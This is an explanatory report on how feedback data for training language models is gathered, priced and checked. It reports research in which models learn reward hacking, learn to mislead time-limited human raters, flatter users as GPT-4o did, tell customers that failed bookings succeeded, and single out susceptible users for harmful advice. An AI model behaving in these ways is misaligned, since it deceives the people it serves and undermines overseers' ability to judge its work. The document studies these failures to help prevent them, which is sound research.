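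Human reviewers and a language model compared these annotations with what the staff wrote to customers. If a staff member marked a cancellation policy as irrelevant but then told the customer to cancel under it, the reviewers counted a conflict. The team filtered the data and retrained all three models. An update now took weeks, down from three months when Airbnb collected annotations separately from live work, using spreadsheets and a labelling tool.

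| Measure | Before | Trained on separate annotations | Trained on live annotations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found in the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Relevant documents among the top 8 | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Overlap with the sources people cited | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |

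In direct comparisons, people preferred the new system's replies 60% of the time and the old system's 33%. Staff also adopted its suggestions 4.5% more often. That increase may reflect better suggestions, but it could also come from staff anchoring more on whatever the system suggested.

Separate annotations produced between about 40% and 70% of each gain in the table, so live collection accounts for at most the rest. Even that advantage is uncertain, because the test cases came from the live system and may have favoured models trained on the same kind of data. When the team switched off the language model that filters out unreliable annotations, live data gave the same results as separate annotations on both document measures and on citations. Collecting feedback during real work may therefore have helped only because the team also filtered it, discarding 14.3% of the examples for the search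 and ranking models and 34.5% of those for the model that writes replies.

Whether staff adopted a reply was a useful check on their stated preferences. Training on clear preferences alone raised helpfulness from 0.694 to 0.766 but lowered the citation score from 0.123 to 0.109. When the team kept only replies that staff had also adopted, helpfulness was 0.718 and the citation score rose to 0.137. Perhaps people choose a reply for its tone but hesitate to send one that relies on the wrong policy.

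In about 2,000 cases, Zhao and colleagues also tested whether staff could give their feedback after replying. The delay made no difference for most steps, but reviewers agreed with the notes on missing documents 76.5% of the time when staff wrote them during the case and 63.9% when they wrote them afterwards. People seem to quickly forget to mention the knowledge that the system lacks, so the team recommends collecting it at once whenever the customer can wait.

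Each step took a median of one to two minutes. Adding the medians gives nearly six minutes per case, or about an hour a day for someone who annotates 11 cases. The team reports, without giving figures, that these staff remained about as productive as their colleagues. It warns of fatigue over longer periods and has not yet measured customer satisfaction or how quickly cases were resolved.

The same feedback helped a stronger model much less. It raised the helpfulness of an 8-billion-weight Llama model from 0.379 to 0.606, but that of a 70-billion-weight one only from 0.632 to 0.644. A company may still prefer the smaller model. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for over 30,000 NVIDIA employees. A fine-tuned 8-billion-weight model replaced a 70-billion-weight one for directing questions to the right part of the system, with 96% accuracy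 and 70% less delay.

### What exploration costs users

Exploration means showing people outputs that the system doesn't currently rate highest, in order to learn from their reactions. Airbnb's staff always saw two replies, so they could tell the company when the less obvious one was better. A system that shows only its highest-rated answer can't get this feedback. Cursor's Tab model, for instance, learned to hide suggestions with less than a 25% chance of acceptance, so programmers had no chance to accept them.

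Exploratory outputs, which a system shows to collect feedback, are often worse for the user. Microsoft's *Improving AI Systems with Human Feedback and no Heartburn* describes an experiment in which more than 600 people looked for a film on an invented streaming service. A panel recommended five films, and the researchers replaced from zero to five of them with random ones. One or two random films had no significant effect on how relevant or helpful people found the panel. With three or more, ratings fell and people interacted with the recommendations much less, so too much exploration reduces the feedback it is meant to collect.

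One or two random films may still have done some harm, even though the effect wasn't significant. If the groups were of equal size, each had only about a hundred people, which is too few to rule out a small loss. Films are also easy to skip, whereas somebody has to read a support system's weak second reply before rejecting it. If an assistant offers only one draft, a random choice could spoil the whole email. Developers can reduce these problems by exploring only among acceptable outputs, or by exploring when the person has time to compare options.

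### What people learn from correcting a model

Correcting a model can also strengthen or weaken the person's own knowledge. A worker who compares her answer with the assistant's may notice a policy she had forgotten. Or she may stop looking policies up because the drafts always seem to include them. If she does, after a while she can no longer tell when a draft is wrong, and the developer loses a source of corrections.

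In reciprocal learning, researchers design a system so that people and models teach each other, but there is little evidence on how much people gain. Dell'Acqua writes in his summary that recruiters with the less accurate AI learned to work with it and improved. However, when he compared the first and second halves of the main task, he found minimal differences in accuracy, although people did get faster.

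Feeling better informed isn't good evidence of learning. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, annotators who saw AI suggestions for the vaccine conversations said they understood the task and the community better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding of the task. *Trusting the Tool* cites a stronger result from office-type work, where people who got fluent help felt they understood the work well but learned the least.

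Researchers would have to test people later without the AI to find out whether they gain or lose skill, but most experiments end with the joint task. Vaccaro and colleagues say that their 2026 estimates can't show how collaboration affects learning or skill retention. Asking workers for their own opinion before showing them the AI's draft would probably also help them build or keep skill, because they keep practising the judgement and see immediately where the AI disagrees, though they still need to find out who was right.

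## When approval and success come apart

A customer may thank a shop for an email that gives the wrong refund date, because he won't know it is wrong until the money fails to arrive. Approval is what a person says or shows about a result, while success is whether the result serves its purpose. Developers want success, but they record approval because it is easy to collect.

Suppose a system succeeds at a share $s$ of its tasks, and people approve of a share $a_1$ of its successes and a share $a_0$ of its failures. Among the results people approve of, the share that really succeeded is

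$$P(\text{success} \mid \text{approval}) = \frac{s\,a_1}{s\,a_1 + (1-s)\,a_0}$$

Kongsilp estimated how often simulated customers of an AI service agent expressed approval after the agent succeeded and after it failed, using a small model to classify each customer's last words. By this measure, customers of an online shop expressed approval after 50% of successes and 6% of failures, while airline customers did so after 6% of successes and 30% of failures. If the agent succeeded at 20% of its tasks in both settings, about 68% of the approved shop conversations would be successes, but only about 5% of the approved airline conversations would be. The right outcome at the airline was sometimes to refuse the request, which may be why customers there so rarely expressed approval after a success.

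People approve of failures for several reasons. The customer can't see the finance office's records. The shop worker could look up the refund rule, but she may not have time, and if the email made a legal claim, she might not have the skill to check it. Someone who knows that the assistant failed may still thank it for trying. People also like to hear that they are right. A remedy for one problem may not help with another. More time to review an email helps the worker, but not a customer who has no way to check the assistant's claims.

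### How training makes a small gap larger

Even if approval usually accompanies success, training also rewards answers that win approval without succeeding. If a reward model scores some bad answers too highly, the policy gets more reward by producing more of them. This can lead to over-optimisation, where the measured reward keeps rising while real quality falls.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human raters and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on its choices between pairs of answers. They then selected answers with a small reward model and checked how the large one scored them.

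The simplest way to do this is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes $n$ answers and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The model's weights don't change, but the answers that users see are no longer typical of the model. The KL distance measures how far they have moved:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Writing $d$ for the square root of this distance, the team found that the true reward followed

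$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality rises at first and $\beta$ how strongly the reward model's errors pull it down. The slope of this curve is $\alpha - 2\beta d$, so the peak is at

$$d^* = \frac{\alpha}{2\beta}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{\alpha^2}{4\beta}$$

The gain falls to zero at twice that value of $d$. The table shows the curve for the illustrative values $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$.

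| Answers to choose from | KL distance | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

Stopping early loses fairly little, since stopping at half of $d^*$ gives 75% of the largest possible gain for any $\alpha$ and $\beta$. The developer still needs some measure of true quality to find the peak, because the reward model's score keeps rising past it.

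For reinforcement learning, the best fit was $d(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$, which also rises and then falls. A KL penalty did not improve the true reward at a given distance from the starting model. It had the same kind of effect as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Random errors in the ratings can't easily explain the fall. If the reward model's score were true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed, choosing answers by score would still raise true quality, but by less than the score rose. If quality and noise had equal variances, half the measured gain would be real. Since true quality fell, the reward model must have had errors of another kind, such as consistently giving higher scores for some feature of bad answers. Disagreement among raters is therefore less dangerous than a mistake they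 share.

This result is now mainly of historical interest. It comes from experiments on GPT-3-era models that used another model in place of people. Later work has kept the general idea but changed the details. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-weight reward model as the truth and studied how the height of the peak depends on the number of comparisons, $M$. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the peak rose roughly in line with $\sqrt{\ln M}$. If the relationship were exactly proportional, 500 times as many comparisons would raise the peak by only about 40%. A curve in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but with either one, extra comparisons soon add little. Their theory also suggests that each doubling of the data justifies only about 0.7 more KL distance. They did not study the fall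 after the peak, and they selected among answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy.

Flawed scores don't always produce a peak. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same amount to every answer's score, which does no harm because the ranking stays correct. Which answers the reward model misjudges matters more. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) compared reward models that reversed the ranking of the best answers with ones that reversed the ranking of the worst, and found that errors among the best answers did far more damage. Results could look acceptable at a small KL distance and then collapse as it grew. A developer with a limited budget should therefore probably ask raters to compare good answers with each other rather than with obviously bad ones.

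Quality can also fall at a very small KL distance. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning model whose accuracy on 84 test questions dropped from 50% to 33% between the 15th and 45th training steps while its reward rose. The KL distance was still below 0.01, so a limit on KL distance alone wouldn't have prevented the decline. By the end of training, on a larger set of 320 questions, the model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right and corrected only 4 of its earlier mistakes. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and more legal jargon.

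The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation across model sizes and training methods, including DPO, which has no separate reward model. The usual remedy is to collect new judgements on the policy's current answers. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), an expert model supplied the feedback. A reward model trained only on the expert's scores failed within 200 steps of reinforcement learning. New feedback corrected it, but the policy soon over-optimised against the corrected version too. A reward model also trained on the expert's written comments was more resistant to over-optimisation.

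*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) compares the unearned part of the reward to economic rent and concludes from controlled experiments that frequent audits reduce it. Averaging several reward models is another option, but according to the paper, models with the same pretraining tend to make the same errors.

### Raters who run out of time

Over-optimisation against a reward model does limited harm if people can see that the answers have become worse. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice. They trained 7-billion-parameter models with ordinary RLHF, without instructing them to mislead anyone. The two tasks, answering questions about long passages and writing short programs, had known correct answers.

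The team then asked 35 people with experience in reading tasks and 10 student programmers to judge whether answers were correct. The readers had three minutes to check an answer against a passage of about 5,000 tokens, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Participants earned more for correct judgements, and none of them knew whether the model had produced an answer before or after training.

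| | Questions, general reward model | Questions, specialised reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (percentage points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Raters' error rate | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers that raters accepted | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The answers became hardly any more correct, so almost all of the extra approval was undeserved. With the specialised reward model, the readers did worse than guessing. Between 71% and 90% of the raters in each test made more errors after training, so the effect didn't come from a few careless people. The programmers spent slightly longer on the later programs and wrote slightly more tests, so lower effort doesn't explain it either.

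The team concluded from the raters' comments that the wrong answers had become more consistent and seemed better supported. The programs had become harder to read, and they often passed the simple tests people tend to write even when they failed the full set. A developer who checks a few outputs by hand could easily make the same mistakes as these raters.

The programming result is less direct evidence about human feedback than the others because the reward was a substitute for people's judgements. Wen and colleagues had too few of these judgements to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. This reward correlated with people's decisions at 0.59, close to the 0.63 between one person and another. The models were also small by current standards, and raters with more time or skill might have done better.

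One remedy is to reward the true outcome. When the team rewarded the model for correct answers, accuracy improved, and the remaining wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning itself, caused the problem. But this remedy requires known answers, and many developers use human raters because they don't have them.

Assisted evaluation means giving raters tools that make checking easier. A model might split a long answer into parts, write test cases, criticise the answer, or argue against another model in front of the rater. Wen and colleagues recommend this kind of help but didn't test it, and they note that most research on it hasn't used subtle, misleading errors. They tested a detector that looks for signs of deception in a model's internal activity. It was very good at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately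 trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on the models from this experiment.

### Polite thanks and hidden failures

Compared with paid raters, ordinary users have less reason to check an answer and more reason to be polite. Kongsilp studied small models that learned for weeks from simulated users of this kind. Each day an agent attempted 30 tasks, and each night it trained on the attempts a judge had accepted. The 127 runs lasted up to a year, and each used one of three judges: one with access to the true outcome, the agent itself, or a separate small model that read the user's reaction.

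Most of the runs used a simulated online shop, where the agent had to find and buy a suitable product. When agents were judged on the true outcome, their average score rose from 13 to 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. Agents that judged their own work improved at first and then declined, even if they heard the user's reaction before judging. Five such runs lasted a year, and their average score peaked at 52 around day 6 and ended at 5.

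The most sudden drops in performance came from misread politeness. In one experiment, some users responded to a failed search by warmly thanking the agent for trying and then leaving, and the model that read their reactions mistook several of these farewells for approval. Three of five runs trained on one to three of these misread failures on the first night. Their scores fell to between 0 and 3 the next day and never recovered. An agent that learned from reactions had at most six examples to train on that night, so a single misreading could affect a large share of its training data. The agents in these runs mainly lost the habit of completing a purchase, which was also most of what an agent had to learn to succeed.

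Kongsilp then tried abstaining, or learning only from reactions that were clear verdicts. A new version of the reader first checked whether the user had judged the result at all, then whether the judgement was favourable. On recorded reactions, it mistook 1.0% of polite complaints and farewells for success, down from 15.8% for the previous version. Four of five runs using it scored 53 to 60 after two weeks, close to the 63 achieved with the true outcome. The fifth collapsed after training on one polite farewell.

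Abstaining also made the new reader recognise fewer real acceptances, 59% compared with 70%. The agent trained on only about two examples a day, while agents judged by the true outcome had about twenty. By day 60 the four good runs had dropped to between 9 and 22, although at least 90% of their training examples were correct. The shortage of examples may have caused the drop, but Kongsilp didn't test this by limiting the other agents to two examples a day.

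Reading reactions more carefully doesn't help when the user is wrong about the outcome. In the customer-service runs described earlier, where customers couldn't see the database, 80% of the examples that the careful reader accepted were failures for which customers had sincerely thanked the agent. After training on these examples, the larger agents, with 1.7 billion weights, completed 4% of test tasks, down from 23%.

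Even when the larger agents learned from true outcomes, their overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of their training examples came from airline tasks, where they succeeded most often, and they got worse at the shop and telephone tasks. On airline tasks alone, though, agents that learned from true outcomes finished with a 35% success rate, compared with 2% for those that learned from reactions. Checking outcomes keeps failures out of the training data, but the developer also has to balance the kinds of task in that data.

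Across 97 two-week runs in the online shop, the share of failures among an agent's lessons had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its final score. Part of this correlation is circular, because an agent that has collapsed produces mostly failures to learn from. The correlation also weakens to −0.61 without the runs judged by the true outcome, which had no failed lessons and all scored about 62. The first night gives better evidence, because all the agents began at about the same level. Seven of the 20 runs that learned from reactions trained on a failure that night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Only one of the other 13 ended below 28, and that run had never accepted anything to learn from.

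The study is a single-author preprint dated November 2026, and no real people took part. Kongsilp designed the shop's polite users and also added an example to the careful reader's labelling guide that was almost identical to the farewells that had caused the collapses. The 1.0% error rate may therefore be too optimistic for real users. Most conditions had only three to five runs. Larger models may also cope better with a few bad examples.

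### Flattery in GPT-4o

In April 2025, approval from real ChatGPT users helped to produce a clear case of sycophancy, a model's tendency to say what pleases the user instead of what is correct or useful. The faulty GPT-4o update described earlier had been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its longer account, OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But they can also favour agreeable answers. The company believes that adding them, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

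A small change in weights can have this effect. Suppose an honest answer scores 1 point higher than a flattering one on the main signal, and 2 points lower on users' ratings. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the main signal $1-w$, the honest answer's advantage is

$$(1-w) - 2w = 1 - 3w$$

With $w = 0.2$ the honest answer scores 0.4 higher than the other, and with $w = 0.4$ it scores 0.2 lower. If the starting model was equally likely to write either answer and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the best policy would give the honest answer about 98% of the time in the first case and about 12% in the second. These numbers are invented, as OpenAI hasn't published the real weights. Its early assessment was that several changes may have contributed to the flattery, though each had looked beneficial by itself. It also says that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the flattery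 worse. So the ratings probably played a part, but we can't tell from the company's account how large a part.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy in their hands-on testing, partly because some of them were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also had no release test for sycophancy. The company chose to release the update, giving more weight to the good results from users than to the testers' impressions. Two days after the release was complete, it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, and it later withdrew the update.

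OpenAI promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases even when an A/B test looked good. It also said it would test for sycophancy and give more weight to hands-on trials. These steps address the failure directly because they add a judgement that doesn't depend on whether users were pleased. The company published no figures on how well they work.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter account from 29 April 2025, OpenAI blames too much attention to short-term feedback and promises to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Delayed ratings could help with some failures, since a customer asked about the refund email two weeks later would know whether the money had come. But the account doesn't report a test of this approach, and people may stay satisfied for a long time with advice that was merely pleasant. Kongsilp suggests using later events, such as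 a returned product or a cancelled booking, instead of asking the user again. That avoids the effect of politeness on ratings, but it is also untested.

### Learning which users to please

An average over all users can hide serious harm to a few of them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took an 8-billion-parameter model that had already been trained for safety and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations covered personal problems, bookings, risky decisions and politics. When the simulated users rewarded harmful answers, the model learned within a few rounds to give them. For instance, it learned to tell customers that a failed booking had gone through, because they couldn't see the error.

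The team then made only some users susceptible, meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to identify them from the information it had about them. It gave harmful answers almost only to them and appropriate advice to everyone else. At that rate, someone who reads 50 random conversations has about a one in three chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. Scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity also hardly changed, and with 2% susceptible users they were no different from the original model's.

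Paid raters are probably less exposed to this, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can learn what persuades raters in general, as in the experiments by Wen and colleagues, but not what persuades a particular rater.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. First, they mixed examples from safety datasets into the training data. Even when these made up 75% of the data, harmful behaviour in the conversations about personal problems fell only a little, while scores on some of the standard tests improved. A developer relying on those tests might wrongly conclude that the problem had gone. Second, they had another AI model remove conversations with harmful answers before training. This often helped, but in the booking conversations the model being trained stopped lying about failed bookings and began to discourage customers from booking.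 The filter was worse at recognising this behaviour, and a customer might never notice it.

The users in these experiments were artificial, and the team calls one of its settings unrealistic. Their argument holds if even a small minority of real users reward bad advice, which is plausible, but the experiments can't show how often a deployed product would learn to exploit them. The GPT-4o episode confirms that users' ratings can push a real product towards flattery. OpenAI described a general change in the model's behaviour, though, so the episode isn't evidence of a model targeting such users.

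Delayed ratings might not solve this problem, and could make it worse. If a model is rewarded for how users feel much later, training can also favour answers that gradually change what they want or believe. Williams and colleagues tried training over conversations of up to ten steps and found no more harm than with one or two, but the training was too unstable for the result to be conclusive.

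## What feedback costs and when AI feedback can replace it

Giving raters more time may help them catch misleading answers, but their time makes up much of the cost of feedback. An AI model can make the same kinds of judgement for a small fraction of the price, though whether the saving is worthwhile depends on what the AI gets wrong.

### What goes into the price of a label

A label is one recorded judgement, such as a rating or a choice between two drafts. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, lists what its team spent on human labels for 5,000 comments. The team recruited raters through the platform Prolific at £9 an hour. It paid them £162 for the main work, £54 for a pilot and £18 for a short test, and paid Prolific £77.92. The total was $416, or 8.3 cents per comment, and only 52% of it went to the main work. The team kept 1,200 comments for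 evaluation, so dividing the total among the 3,800 training labels gives 11 cents each.

More generally, the cost of one usable judgement is

$$c = \frac{w\,t\,(1+f) + F/N}{(1-h)(1-d)}$$

where $w$ is the hourly pay, $t$ is the time per judgement in hours, $f$ is the platform's fee as a share of pay, and $F/N$ is the cost of recruiting and training raters, spread over $N$ judgements. Of those judgements, a share $h$ are test questions and the developer discards a share $d$ of the rest. Suppose a rater earns $20 an hour and takes three minutes, which is $1 in pay. With a fee of one third, 20 cents for recruitment and training, 10% test questions and 15% discarded work, a usable judgement costs $2. If three people judge every pair of drafts, each pair costs $6.

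*Reverse Supervision at Scale* (2025) also counts data cleaning, computing, delay, and risks such as bias as costs. Delay can do a lot of harm even when labels are cheap, because the faulty model stays in use until the new labels arrive.

### Checking the raters

Developers can hide test questions with known answers among a rater's ordinary work and stop using people who get too many wrong. A reliable test needs many questions. With 10 questions and a pass mark of 7, someone who guesses between two drafts passes about 17% of the time, while a rater with 75% accuracy fails about 22% of the time. With 40 questions and a pass mark of 25, the guesser passes about 8% of the time and the more accurate rater fails about 3% of the time.

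Test questions usually need clear answers, so passing them shows that a rater is paying attention but not that they can judge difficult cases. A badly chosen "known" answer can also penalise accurate raters. For example, if the answer comes from a majority who wrongly think refunds take three days, the one rater who knows the rule is marked wrong.

Collecting three labels per pair and taking the majority catches occasional slips, but the developer doesn't always need to pay for the third label. When the first two raters agree, a third can't change the majority. Two independent raters who are each right 75% of the time disagree on 37.5% of pairs. Asking a third rater only about those pairs takes an average of 2.375 judgements per pair instead of 3, which saves 21% and produces the same majority labels.

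Test questions and repeated labels can both fail as checks if raters use AI to answer. A rater who earns a fixed sum per pair can finish sooner by pasting the drafts into a chatbot, and the developer ends up paying human rates for AI labels. The chatbot will probably pass clear-cut test questions. If three raters use the same chatbot, they will mostly agree, so repeated labels won't reveal the problem. Like labels made with AI suggestions, these labels would also make an AI judge seem to agree with people more than it does.

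Test questions would work better if attentive people could answer them correctly but chatbots couldn't, though such questions become harder to find as models improve. Paying raters by the hour weakens their incentive to rush. Developers can also look for answers that arrive too quickly, but a rater can easily avoid detection by waiting before clicking.

### Auctions for preference data

A developer could let raters bid for the work instead of setting a price. In a Vickrey auction, each rater privately names the lowest payment they would accept. The lowest bidder gets the job, and the developer pays them the second-lowest bid. If one rater asks $40 for a batch and the others ask $55 and $70, the first rater earns $55. She wouldn't earn more by asking $50, and she would lose the job by asking $60, so she has no reason to hide her true price. But the lowest bidder may be the most careless, so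 the developer still has to measure quality.

*VickreyFeedback* (Zhang and Duan, 2024) adapted the idea to buying answers from AI models. Each model submits an answer and declares the answer's quality. The buyer keeps the best two answers as a comparison and pays both sellers according to the quality declared for the second-best. Zhang and Duan simulated this with about 64,000 requests from an existing dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the declared quality. With a quarter of the data, training on these pairs produced a better model than training on the usual pairs, which match the best answer with a random other answer. With more data, the usual pairs worked better, unless training gave extra weight to pairs with a large gap in quality.

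The simulation assumed that sellers were honest, so it couldn't test whether the auction would keep them honest. The payment rule may encourage exaggeration, because the second-best seller's own declaration sets its payment. The paper suggests measuring quality by answer length when no better measure exists. A buyer can check the length, but a seller can increase it by padding the answer. No human raters took part, so it is unclear whether an auction would make human preference data cheaper or better.

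### Prices then and now

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, estimated that a human comparison of two summaries cost $0.67 and an AI comparison $0.06, at 2023 prices. The human figure was based on Google's labelling prices, which depended on the number of words to read. It excluded the cost of training raters or hiring experts. The AI figure covered two requests to GPT-4, with the order of the summaries swapped because AI judges tend to favour one position.

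The experiment used Google's PaLM 2 models. People preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those of its starting model 71% of the time. For a policy trained on human labels, the figure was 73%. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63% and 64%. When people compared the two policies directly, neither had a clear advantage. Human evaluators judged 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels for harmlessness, and 76% after training on human labels. These models are old, but the comparison is still useful because both policies learned from labels on the same pairs of answers.

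AI labels have since become much cheaper. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) paid about one or two cents for a complete example, in which one model wrote two answers and another chose between them. Most of the money went on having each pair judged 32 times. With a single judgement, an example for their helpfulness task would have cost about a twentieth of a cent. They estimated the human price, $1.30, from a 2022 project.

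*Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) priced about 15 million judgements of whether a passage was useful for a search query. Human labels would have cost $1.37 million, while AI labels cost $339 in computing. The search model trained on human labels still performed better when the test resembled the training data.

| Source | Type of label | Human | AI |
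|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Comparison of summaries, 2023 prices | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Comparison for helpfulness | $1.30 | $0.010 |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Comparison of summaries | $1.30 | $0.019 |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Hate speech | $0.083 | $0.001 |
| *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* | Usefulness of a passage | $0.09 | $0.00002 |

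Expert labels cost far more, though public data on their prices is poor. *How AI Labs Are Hiring People to Train Models* (Lu, 2025), a recruiting company's blog post, lists hourly rates from $15 for beginners to more than $500 for specialists. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, Zhu and Kang assume that one high-quality example costs $100. An expert who earns $200 an hour and spends half an hour on an example would cost that much in pay alone.

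### Human data and computing

When a developer fine-tunes a small model, labels can cost far more than computing. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on 10,000 examples takes about an hour on a processor that rents for $1.75 an hour. At the paper's price of $0.50 to $1 per human label, labeling those examples would cost $5,000 to $10,000.

Zhu and Kang estimate that data labelling cost 3.1 times as much as computing in 2024. They compared the revenue of labelling companies with the cost of the computing used in the final training runs of leading models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The revenue includes work for other models and customers, while the computing figure leaves out earlier experiments and the cost of building data centres. The ratio is therefore weak evidence of how the largest developers divide their whole budgets.

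Broader estimates give human data a much smaller share. Lu cites a 2025 estimate by *Time* magazine that each leading AI company spends roughly $1 billion a year on human data. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has reportedly misjudged its cash burn by $80 billion*, OpenAI expected to spend over $9 billion on training in 2025, so $1 billion would be about 11% of that. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

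### The cost of a bit

A cheap label can still be poor value if it carries little information. By the formula given earlier, a comparison from a human rater who is right 75% of the time carries about 0.19 bits, so at $0.67 per comparison, each bit costs $3.55. A comparison from an AI judge that is right 70% of the time carries about 0.12 bits, so at $0.06 per comparison, each bit costs $0.51, a seventh of the human price. With Banerjee and colleagues' prices for helpfulness, the same accuracies give $6.89 per bit for the human and $0.09 for the AI.

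Like the earlier calculations, this one assumes independent errors, so it can be misleading. The shop's emails might raise 1,000 kinds of question, such as how to state a deadline or when to offer a discount. If people make independent mistakes, nine human labels cost $6.03 per kind, and the majority is right for 95% of the kinds. If the AI judge always gets the same 700 kinds right and the other 300 wrong, one AI label costs 6 cents per kind and is right for 70% of them. A second AI label adds another 6 cents per kind but no new information.

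More labels could even make things worse, because a reward model trained on thousands of consistent labels would predict the 300 wrong preferences with high confidence.

Real AI judges probably make both kinds of error. Lee and colleagues averaged 16 judgements from the same model, with some randomness in its reasoning each time. Agreement with people fell from 78.0% to between 72.8% and 76.2%, depending on the amount of randomness. The randomness may have made the reasoning worse, so this isn't a clean test, but averaging didn't remove the errors. In Banerjee and colleagues' experiment, the judge's 32 votes on a pair matched their own majority about 90% of the time. This shows that the judge was consistent, but it would also be consistent if it made the same mistake every time.

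### Does the judge agree with people where it matters?

The argument for replacing human feedback has three premises: the AI judge's judgments match people's where it matters, its errors differ from those of the model being trained, and it can already predict what people want. If all three are true, there is little reason to keep paying people for labels.

Average agreement can overstate how well an AI judge matches people. Lee and colleagues compared their judge's 78% agreement on summaries with the 73% to 77% agreement between people. But they tested the judge only on pairs where the human rater had been highly confident, which are probably easier. Without that filter, its best agreement was 69% for helpfulness and 72% for harmlessness. Agreement also didn't predict the final result very well. For helpfulness, a reward model trained on AI labels predicted 67.8% of people's choices and one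 trained on human labels predicted 76.0%, yet people liked the resulting policies about equally.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a fixed budget is better spent on human or AI-made examples by fine-tuning three models with 7 or 8 billion weights on each. For helpfulness, $1,000 bought 769 human examples or about 98,000 AI-made ones. At every budget up to $1,000, the AI-made data did at least as well as the human data. Most of the benefit of AI-made data came from the first few hundred dollars, and one model got worse when the team spent more. On helpfulness, two of the three models did better with $13,000 of human data than they had with any amount of AI-made data. On summaries, human data never matched AI-made data.

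This is good evidence for starting with AI-made data on a small budget, but it doesn't show that the AI's judgements were better. The models being trained first imitated the preferred answers. The AI-made examples contained answers from a newer model that had already learned to follow instructions, while the human data for summaries dated from 2020. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better answers to imitate.

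An AI judge also decided which model had won. It agreed with two members of the team on 66% to 78% of pairs, while the two members agreed with each other on 80% of helpfulness pairs and 60% of summary pairs. The judge therefore seems about as reliable as a person. However, each figure comes from only 50 pairs, so it could easily be off by 10 percentage points, and the team didn't run the same check on the separate judge that had labelled the training data.

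The source of the human data mattered too. Models improved steadily with more examples from HelpSteer3, whose annotators followed written guidelines. Training on examples from SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit votes, left them worse than they were without training. People may vote for a comment because it is funny or because they saw it first, so developers can't assume data is good just because people produced it.

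### Does the judge make different mistakes?

A model can improve by training on its own judgements. In one of Lee and colleagues' tests, the same model wrote the answers and scored them. People preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66% of the time. This may be because recognising a good answer is easier than writing one, and because the scoring instructions listed helpfulness and honesty as qualities to look for.

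These gains can run out quickly. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* tested two models with graders based on the same models. Alibaba's Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI safety. The team measured how much of the possible improvement each method achieved:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_{\max} - R_0}$$

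Here $R_0$ is the expert's average score for the original model, $R$ is the score after training, and $R_{\max}$ is the score when the expert grades every training answer. The model's own grader recovered only 8% for Qwen3-8B and 39% for Haiku 4.5, even though the team used the expert to find the best point to stop training. Further training led to over-optimisation.

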